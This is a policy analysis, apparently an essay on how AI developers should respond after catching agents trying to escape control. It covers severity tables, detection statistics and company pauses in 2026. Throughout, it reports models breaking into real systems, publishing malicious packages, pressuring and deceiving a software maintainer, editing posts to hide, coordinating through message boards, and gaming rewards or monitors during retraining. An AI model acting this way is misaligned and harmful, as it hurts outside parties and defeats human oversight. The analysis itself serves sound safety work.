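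The argument about competition has some force, because a pause that only hands the lead to a less careful company might not make anyone safer. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive. The change looks a lot like the government's decision to protect the houses on the flood plain. Anthropic did change the policy openly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and breaking it during an emergency.

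The case is weaker evidence against shorter pauses after incidents. Anthropic's original promise could have required it to stop until adequate safeguards existed, which might have taken years. A rival gains much less from a pause of two hours or two weeks.

OpenAI's record of following rules set in advance was mixed in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company slowed development, as its Preparedness Framework required, even though doing so was expensive. Eleven days later, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

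OpenAI says the new version will extend the old one. Most of the framework dates from 2023, so there was good reason to update it. But until a company publishes its new rules, outsiders can't tell whether they are stricter than the old ones.

Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by delaying new ones for two years. Two years would be far too long for AI, but a developer could apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only after 90 days' public notice. No loosened rule should apply to an incident already under way. A developer could also write this commitment into a contract with customers or an insurer, so that it could not waive the commitment alone.

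### The parts of a sound plan

A plan should include responses between doing nothing and withdrawing the model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams for models already in use, makes this point. Its options range from restricting particular users or abilities to shutting the model down entirely. It also recommends that developers get customers to accept such measures in advance. This advice is still useful for public products, but OpenAI's incidents of 2026 happened largely in training and testing, where the developer itself is using the model.

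*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) uses both severity and persistence to grade events in which an agent escapes control. Persistence belongs in a response plan because an agent that deletes a test database and then stops when ordered may be less worrying than one that does no damage but keeps escaping.

The US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers the whole course of an incident in ten practices.

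| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | Work with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public |

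The closest practice to a response plan fixed in advance is what the agencies call a control policy. It sets out the intended responses to defined scenarios and the software to carry them out automatically. The agencies also recommend severity scores, drills, and a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. The channel is useful because the victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

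According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before training, testing or deployment, and one assessment can cover several runs. They also want organisations to record each decision to resume and the remaining risk accepted. If OpenAI had needed such a record on 7 July, someone would have had to write down why the agents were safe to restart, and might then have asked what other teams had seen.

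The guidance is voluntary, although National Law Review predicts it will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder notes that the guidance's monitoring layers omit identity, meaning the accounts and tokens an agent uses to act. Responders who can't see those may stop an agent but leave one of its tokens working. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guidance, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

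Drills test whether people will use the authority they formally have. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a fictional incident and decide what to do as they would in a real one. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes an exercise that tested a draft response playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

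Developers can also base drills on real incidents. For example, the organiser could give the on-call team the alert of 27 June and leave the May observation in another team's notes. The head of security would be unreachable, and someone from research would insist that the tests had to finish by Friday. The organiser would measure how long the team took to stop the run and note whether anyone found the May observation.

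### A sample severity table

The table below is an example that a company would have to adapt to its own staff and systems. If an event fits two levels, the higher one applies. Anything that has stopped stays stopped until someone with the authority to restart it records a decision to do so.

In the credential case, a blocked attempt to copy the password is level 1, and another attempt to get the same password is level 2. If the agent logs in with it, the case is level 3. The warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July 2026 would all have been level 3, so the security team could not have restarted the hacking tests on its own. A table that would have caught a past incident is easy to write, so a company should test its own version on cases that its writers haven't seen.

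| Level | Sign | What stops | Who may stop it | Whom to tell | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor blocks one action outside the task | That action, immediately | The monitor | The user | The user, within their own project |
| 2 | The agent tries again to get something the monitor has refused, or gets past a limit inside its own project | The session, immediately | The monitor, the user or anyone on call | The on-call safety reviewer | A reviewer outside the project |
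| 3 | The agent uses access nobody gave it, disables a monitor, reaches the internet from a sealed environment, or coordinates with agents it should not contact | The session immediately, and every agent on the task after 30 minutes unless responders show that the flag is false | The monitor or anyone on call | The heads of safety and security, and the owner of any system involved | The heads of safety and security together, in writing |
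| 4 | The agent enters another organisation's systems, copies model weights without permission, or keeps working after a stop | Every agent that runs on the model and can use tools, immediately | The monitor or anyone on call | Senior leadership, the board's safety committee and everyone affected | Senior leadership, after people outside the project have checked the containment |

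## What one caught attempt shows about a model

If one agent in a thousand tries to disable its monitor, the other 999 may have done nothing wrong, but they run on the same model. How long they should stay stopped depends on what the attempt shows about them. To judge that, reviewers need to agree on what counts as an attempt and estimate how common attempts are.

### What counts as a caught attempt

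A caught attempt is an action that reviewers judge to be an attempt at escape, sabotage or disabling oversight, whether it was detected before or after it succeeded. A plan that the agent considers in its reasoning and then drops is not an attempt, because the agent didn't act on it. The agent must also have acted to bring about one of these outcomes, either as a goal or as a step towards something else, so a script that crashes the monitor by accident doesn't count.

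An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task can meet this definition, because the definition doesn't depend on motive. If the coding agent deletes its monitor because the monitor slows down the test, that is an attempt to disable oversight. Copying another service's password breaks a rule too, but it is an attempt at escape only if the operator had confined the agent to its own project. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this kind of unsanctioned behaviour "genie behavior", presumably after the genies who grant a wish in a way nobody wanted.

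When an agent tries to escape because an attacker planted text telling it to, the attempt mainly shows that copies of the model may obey planted text, not that they would try to escape unprompted. Reviewers should therefore count such attempts separately. If another copy of the model wrote the text, as on the July message board, no attacker was involved, and they should count the attempt with the unprompted ones.

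An agent that believes it is in a test is harder to classify. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In the most serious, Mythos 5 was told to attack a fictional company. It was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed the package. The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated.

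Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system, while the original agent had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then added stronger signs that the internet was real and replayed the decision to publish the package. The model acknowledged that possibility 88% of the time instead of about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it received an explicit message that the target was a live public system.

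A harmful action should count as an attempt even if the agent believed it was in a test, because an agent that is wrong about that can do real damage. The action is weaker evidence if the agent was right. In Anthropic's later simulations, its models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake.

An agent that stops itself halfway has still made an attempt. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped when it recognised its target as a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If the chances weren't independent, some copies might never stop.

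### From one copy to every copy

The case for treating one attempt as evidence about a whole model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Copies of a model share the same weights.
2. An agent's behaviour arises from its weights and its situation.
3. Situations like the one that led to the attempt will occur again.
4. Therefore, an attempt by one copy is evidence about what every copy would do.

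The first premise is true of copies of exactly the same version, but not of every model from the same developer. Anthropic had several models continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package. Mythos 5 held back on the next step about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. But at a similar point in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back. An attempt by one version is therefore a good reason to test related models, but a poor basis for predicting how they will behave.

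The second premise leaves out chance. A model's output is partly random, so two copies in an identical situation can do different things. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking its monitor in some situation. A copy that attacks is no worse than the copies that don't, just as a die that lands on six is no different from one that lands on two. Shutting down that copy and starting a fresh one therefore leaves the risk unchanged.

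Chance therefore makes it harder to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but the attempt is still evidence about the other copies. Sometimes the behaviour is also quite repeatable. In a third incident, four separate runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their fictional target and attacked it. This would be stronger evidence of repeatability if there had been five runs in total than if there had been five hundred.

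The third premise is the weakest, because people often catch attempts in unusual settings. A model's overall rate of attempts is the sum, over every type of situation, of

share of sessions in that situation × chance of an attempt there

Suppose a model attempts an escape in 10% of sessions that combine an impossible task with an open network, and never otherwise. If half the sessions in a test combine the two, the model attempts an escape in 5% of test sessions. If only 1 in 1,000 ordinary sessions combines them, the rate is 0.01%, or 100 attempts a day at a million sessions a day. The model has the same weights in both cases and is equally likely to attempt an escape when it encounters that combination.

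The measured rate of severe harm depends heavily on which sessions are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs, or about 1 run in 69 million. The transcripts include vast numbers of sessions that gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anybody. Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and had another AI actively try to provoke bad behaviour. In that test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs.

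One caught attempt is evidence about how every copy of that model version would act in similar situations, though the evidence weakens as the situations become less alike. The attempt can't be put down to one copy in the way that an employee's misconduct can be put down to one person. If a bank teller steals, the bank has no strong reason to think that the other tellers would do the same.

### How many attempts one detection implies

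Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions and its monitor catches one attempt. Earlier tests suggest that the monitor detects half of all attempts, so the best estimate is that agents made two attempts, or one per 5,000 sessions. At that rate, a million sessions a day would include about 200 attempts.

A single event leaves a lot of uncertainty. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the monitor would catch λ attempts per 10,000 sessions on average, the chance that it catches none is e^−λ, and the chance that it catches exactly one is λe^−λ. A 95% interval runs between two values of λ:

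- At the low end, catching one or more would be a 2.5% fluke: 1 − e^−λ = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025.
- At the high end, catching one or fewer would be a 2.5% fluke: (1 + λ)e^−λ = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57.

Doubling these values accounts for the missed attempts, and multiplying by 100 scales them from 10,000 sessions to a million. This gives a range of roughly 5 to 1,100 attempts a day.

Even the low end of the estimate is several attempts a day, so the company shouldn't call the one it caught a one-off, and it has good reason to search for others the monitor missed. But it shouldn't report that its agents make 200 attempts a day as if it had counted them. The company also can't tell from the estimate how much harm the attempts would do or why agents make them. For example, all 200 might be clumsy efforts to get around one broken test.

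The interval accounts only for chance, and other errors could be larger. If the monitor detects 10% of attempts rather than half, the best estimate rises to 1,000 a day and the range to about 25 to 5,600. The calculation also assumes that the 10,000 sessions resemble the million, and that one attempt doesn't make another more likely. The second assumption fails if agents can read each other's messages.

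Selection also biases this calculation, because people do it only after they catch something. Suppose 100 companies each run 10,000 sessions with the same model, and the true rate is only 2 attempts per million sessions. On average, the 100 companies together catch one attempt. The company that catches it would estimate 200 per million, which is 100 times too high, while the other 99 would have nothing to report. Pooling all million sessions would give the right answer.

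The company can narrow the range of its estimate considerably by monitoring all million sessions the next day, if the model is safe enough to run for that day. If agents make 200 attempts, the company should catch about 100. It would catch two or three at the low end of the range and about 560 at the high end.

### The UK tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found real attempts during a routine evaluation. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with a new one. Seven models attempted the exercises in 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the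 live internet in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper reproduced in Willison (2026). AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

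Reading 10 in 122 (8.2%) as a deployment rate would be a serious mistake. Applied to a million ordinary sessions a day, it would predict 82,000 such sessions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the same warning. Most users don't ask an agent to break into a network, and the public versions of these models have the filters that AISI removed. The tasks were hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs could also be very long. The diagram of the worst case covers 34.5 hours, which gives an agent far more chances to misbehave than a ten-minute repair does.

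The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to take seriously, but some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did.

Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, and that setup doesn't explain all of it. In some runs, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended. The tests are therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 will sometimes deceive real people to finish a hacking task when nobody has told it to. They provide almost no evidence about how often it would do so while fixing someone's code.

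Reassuring results from one situation may also not hold in another. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. Mythos 5, one of those models, did try to in AISI's tests, where a person was an obstacle to the agent's goal.

### What the Hugging Face attack showed

The July attack is harder to interpret than a single attempt because hundreds of agents took part and affected each other. There are at least three accounts of its main lesson.

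OpenAI's account emphasises cheating and persistence. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI draws the lesson that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer wants. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026) reports that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and communicate with each other. If this is right, the attack came from faults in training that a developer can find and correct.

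Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators but writing for herself, saw the attack as a much more serious warning. Six months earlier, the publicly known cheating consisted of single agents editing tests or looking up answers. She thought the attack was more than halfway from that to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. After another jump of that size, she argued, agents might try hard to keep a hidden, lasting presence on the company's systems, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. She also worried that later groups would hide their tracks better, so there might not be another warning this clear.

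OpenAI also calls the attack a warning shot, so the two accounts disagree less about how serious it was than about how big a step it is from cheating on a test to trying to take control. The evidence on motive supports OpenAI's account, since the agents' actions were mainly aimed at beating the test's scorer. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that training a model to cheat can produce this kind of attack. In a simplified simulation of the July incident, none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

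But the agents did more than cheat for their own scores. Wijk and colleagues describe some that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Still, the group had a project that could continue after any one agent's run ended. The agent that started the main message board had a designated successor.

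Cotra's argument also doesn't depend on the agents having been hostile. To fool the scorer, they looked for ways to control the systems that recorded their actions, and an agent that wanted to escape human control would do the same. An ordinary fault in training can therefore lead agents to develop dangerous methods. Her forecast is harder to assess, because "more than halfway" has no agreed scale and the records from July can't show how quickly agents' abilities will grow.

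Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* that the main lesson is about the internet, which can establish who is connecting but not whether an agent is acting within the authority delegated to it. He therefore wants better ways to authenticate agents, limit their permissions and trace their actions, rather than a more closed internet. He wrote this on 22 July, more than a month before the detailed reports on how the agents had collaborated.

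One of Anthropic's incidents supports Komaitis's argument about governance, and another undermines it. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it attacked was real but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's systems 69% of the time. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Clear signals about what the model was authorized to do would probably have prevented much of that incident. They would have helped less in July, when many agents knowingly went outside their task. Enforced access limits might still have stopped those agents, so Komaitis is right that governance matters, but their willingness to ignore a limit they understood is an alignment problem.

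### Telling task-driven rule-breaking from a lasting aim

A lasting aim is one that an agent would pursue across different tasks, even when it doesn't help with the current one. Reviewers can't tell from a single attempt whether the agent has such an aim, but some observations would make that explanation much more or less likely.

| Observation | More likely if the agent is task-driven | More likely if it has a lasting aim |
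|---|---|---|
| Reviewers offer a way to end the task without penalty | It accepts and stops | It finds a reason to continue |
| The task has ended | It has no further use for the access it gained | It tries to keep the access |
| It works on unrelated tasks | It breaks whichever rule is in the way | It goes after the same thing each time, such as the monitor or its own weights |
| Breaking the rule would hurt its task | It follows the rule | It breaks the rule anyway |
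| It conceals something | It deceives whoever is blocking the task | It deceives the people who could stop or retrain it, even when this doesn't help the task |

Anthropic tried the first of these with the research model by replaying the incident with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns from the point where its target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times before and during its attack, but a fault in the test prevented it from doing so. Both results fit a task-driven agent much better than one with a plan of its own.

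The July agents show why reviewers should combine several observations. These agents sacrificed their own tasks as part of a shared effort to beat the same scorer, but the sacrifices alone might have suggested a lasting aim. Accepting an offer to stop wouldn't rule out such an aim, because an agent that had one might accept if it suspected that people were watching.

Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 1% chance that an agent has a lasting aim. They expect an agent with such an aim to refuse the offer to stop in 70% of cases, and a task-driven agent to refuse in 5%. If the agent refuses, their estimate should rise to about 12%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to about 66%. One odd result is therefore a good reason to run more tests, but it is far from proof.

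Reviewers should make some of these observations in fresh sessions, because an agent can persist simply because it is continuing what it was already doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Within one session, reviewers could easily mistake this tendency to continue for determination. The tendency can't explain the behavior if copies with no memory of that session keep pursuing the same target in unrelated tasks.

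## What a developer should change after catching an attempt

Suppose reviewers confirm that a coding agent tried to disable its monitor. Other copies of the model may do the same in a similar situation, so ending that session isn't enough. The developer can change the agent's environment, the model itself, or the plans for later models.

### Seven possible changes

| Change | Reason for it | What it leaves unsolved |
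|---|---|---|
| Fix the environment | An impossible task or a hole in the sandbox may have led to the attempt | The model may do the same when it meets another broken task |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | An agent can do less harm with less access | The model's tendency stays the same, and it may find a way round the limit |
| Retrain the model | Training can change the tendency itself | The model may learn to avoid detection instead |
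| Restrict the model to low-risk work | An attempt can do less damage there | Somebody has to predict which work is low-risk |
| Withdraw the model | No copy in service can make another attempt | Users lose the model, and its replacement may have the same fault |
| Slow the next model | Staff have time to find the cause before they build on it | Models already in use stay as they are |
| Ask other developers to slow too | Careful companies lose less ground | The others may refuse, or agree and carry on |

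Good evidence supports fixing the environment, meaning the task together with its tools, files and scoring program. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a disproportionate share of misbehaviour comes from training environments that reward cheating or that nobody can solve without it. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It later trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating had worked or could work. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, although few models would be trained on such a concentrated set of bad tasks.

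Some repairs take little effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to write limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open by mistake. If an agent is instead told "You do not have internet access" and then finds itself online, it may conclude that the internet it sees is simulated.

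But clear instructions don't always work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes UK government tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks. The testers sometimes told the model that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, and in some of those tests it attacked unlisted targets anyway.

Changing the agent's permissions and scaffolding can greatly reduce attempts without retraining. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffolding and instructions. A 100-fold reduction would take a model from 100 attempts a day to one. One attempt a day may be acceptable for an agent that edits spreadsheets, but not for one that can publish software.

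Restricting what an agent can reach is safer than restricting it to low-risk tasks, because it's hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. The agent that reached an outside chatbot in September was trying to identify the author of a blog post, which few people would have called dangerous. OpenAI took a similar approach when it limited access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that Astra's safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

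A developer can slow the next model without stopping all research on it. OpenAI restarted smaller training work under stricter controls after two weeks, but kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold. This order is sensible because a small run can reveal a fault before the company spends much more on a large one.

### How retraining can hide the problem

Much of the training behind these incidents was reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high score. After catching an attempt, a developer can lower the score whenever a monitor flags the same behaviour. The model can then score better either by giving up the behaviour or by continuing it in a form the monitor doesn't flag, and the developer can't tell which happened from the score alone.

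Suppose a model makes 100 attempts in a million sessions and the monitor catches 90. After retraining, the monitor catches 18 in another million sessions. The developer can't tell from that count alone whether the model makes fewer attempts or hides them better. If the monitor still detects 90% of attempts, the model now makes 20 and the monitor misses 2. If the model still makes 100 but hides them better, the monitor misses 82, compared with 10 before the retraining.

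Retraining a model until the flags stop can hide the fault instead of curing it. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of curing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the monitor, and a 70% chance of visibly failing. A developer who continues until the flags stop has a one in three chance of ending up with a hidden fault, however many rounds it takes. If the developer also requires the model to pass a separate test that catches 80% of hidden faults, that chance falls to about 9%. The separate test has to stay out of training, or the model may learn to pass it while keeping the fault.

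Anthropic saw a mild version of this problem in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The company had added a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model earned it by writing excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

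Going back to a version of the model from before it learned a habit is better than training the habit away, because the earlier version has no habit to conceal. But the developer has to notice the habit in time. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 and didn't detect the model's tendency to cheat until late in its training.

A monitor can also run during training without teaching the model to evade it. Anthropic modified the monitor it put into its riskier training environments in August so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it. One possible method is to remove flagged attempts from training, so that the model gets neither a reward nor a penalty for them.

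There is some evidence that retraining can produce real improvement. In the simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of Mythos 5's runs, but in only about 30% of runs by the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models also did best on a test of biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. Anthropic did not use that test in training, and found that adding training environments aimed at good behaviour improved the results.

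However, Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The 30% figure may not predict what the newer models would do on a real network, since they acted harmfully only after recognising the simulation. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A developer relying on that monitor during retraining wouldn't have known there was a break-in to correct.

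Training against one fault may also cause another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected a link to training that teaches models to resist planted instructions, but wasn't certain. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a similar problem on a larger scale, in a model that had become less likely to leave a task unfinished but worse at staying within the user's limits. The same persistence can produce both results, so a developer who trains a model to finish tasks has to keep measuring whether it stays within those limits.

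### The case for withdrawing a model after one attempt

Withdrawal avoids the problem of judging whether retraining has worked. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Reviewers have confirmed the attempt, and no attacker prompted it.
2. Other copies of the same version are likely to act this way in similar situations.
3. Such situations will occur again, and nobody can list them all in advance.
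4. Safeguards will miss some attempts, and a missed one could do serious harm that nobody can undo.
5. No smaller change reduces that risk enough in the time available.
6. Therefore, the developer should withdraw the model until it has a repair it can trust.

The 2026 incidents support the third premise. Mythos 5 accidentally encountered a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but it had never tried an exercise like this.

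The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which is much stronger for some uses of a model than for others. Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and found that the filters on another of its models, Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and that Claude Code's action classifier would have blocked two. Customers with those protections face less risk than researchers who switch them off.

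Suppose a model earns $10 million a week and a repair takes four weeks. Withdrawing the model during the repair costs $40 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents a $1 billion loss with more than a 4% chance of happening in that time. If safeguards would block two-thirds of such losses, the chance without safeguards would have to exceed 12%. Both thresholds assume that the replacement is safe.

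Switching to a newer model can easily make the problem worse. The UK testers measured how often OpenAI's models completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-5.5 never did, though in a smaller set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did in 29.2%, more than four times as often. Anthropic's newer models, however, had improved on a comparable test. A developer should therefore test the possible replacements, including older versions, in the situation that led to the attempt.

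Abandoning one model also doesn't fix a fault in how the company trains its models. OpenAI gave up on the model that reached the chatbot on 20 September, and within days shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority in tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that these were different models.

Another objection is that the evidence is often ambiguous at first. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models had attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of the exercise. After rerunning parts of the incidents, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. This is a reason to make the first withdrawal temporary, since early evidence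 can also make an incident look more innocent than it was.

Suspending a model takes a useful tool away from people who depend on it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the suspension of Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 frustrated many of its customers. Some of them work in cybersecurity, where a capable model can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, argued that restricting access was premature because understanding a weakness is very different from carrying out an operation. His argument is fair when the concern is people who might misuse a model, but weaker when a model has carried out an operation by itself, as Mythos 5 did when it published malicious software and then used a stolen credential.

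A rule that ends a product after one confirmed attempt could also discourage companies from confirming attempts, because the reviewer who confirms one will be unpopular. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, even though much less depended on those decisions.

After catching an attempt, the developer should immediately stop using the model for the kind of work that led to it, and anywhere the model runs without safeguards that would have blocked the action. The argument doesn't justify fully withdrawing every model after one attempt, but full withdrawal is justified if the usual safeguards would have failed too, or if copies of the model pursue the same aim in unrelated tasks. The developer should also keep a secure copy that investigators can run, which the outside team investigating the July attack didn't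 have.

### What companies changed in 2026

Before any of these incidents, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that catching a model trying to escape would persuade its developer to stop. He thought companies might find the evidence debatable and stopping too costly. The events of 2026 are a first test of that forecast.

| Company | Event | First response | Wider change | Duration |
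|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signs of cheating while training Mythos Preview, February | Went back to an earlier checkpoint | Changed the training environments | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic | Faulty training environments, spring | Froze all changes to them | Rebuilt the system and checked every repaired environment | About a month |
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face, July | Ended use of the research model and quarantined its weights | Paused agents in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Some work resumed fairly quickly; much was still paused on 18 August |
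| OpenAI | The same attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Held its largest planned run and required more monitoring | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Break-ins during hacking tests, disclosed in July and August | Paused outside hacking tests, and briefly its own | Paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for training; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
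| OpenAI | Agent reached an outside chatbot, 20 September | Stopped the run and abandoned the model | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra deceived testers and exceeded its authority, September | Cancelled the October release | Began looking for the cause, but kept the base model for later versions | Permanent for this version |

Shlegeris was too pessimistic if he meant that companies would do nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work, and OpenAI gave up two research models and a planned product. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had called commercial pressure the real test of whether OpenAI's restraint would last, and cancelling a release weeks before launch was a meaningful result on that test.

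But none of these responses involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using. The two research models had no customers, and GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reached any. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack, yet outside investigators were still using it in August to read the transcripts. At the end of that month, Anthropic was preparing safety advice for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The companies could reasonably argue that Sol and Mythos 5 had misbehaved only in tests with reduced protection. Still, the forecast has not yet been tested in the hardest case, in which a developer would have to withdraw a popular product.

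The broadest pauses came after agents had reached real outside systems. Companies also acted on internal warnings, as with Anthropic's February and April changes and the cancelled Astra release, but those measures cost less or affected products that weren't yet on sale. Axios quoted Dan Shipper, head of the media and software company Every, as saying that lab researchers had found the problem more widespread and long-running than they first thought.

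Each company also decided for itself what to pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training itself, a contrast Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The two pauses may not have been equally serious, but outsiders had no common standard for comparing them.

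A short pause can be long enough if it fixes the fault, but OpenAI's first pause didn't. The September agent escaped about a month after the company announced its new controls, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades made since July were insufficient. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems appear.

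Other developers have made useful disclosures but are harder to compare, because an account of an incident doesn't by itself show what a company changed afterwards. Meta also reported that a model had escaped a sandbox during testing, and Google contributed to METR's May report on incidents across the industry.

### Asking other developers to slow down

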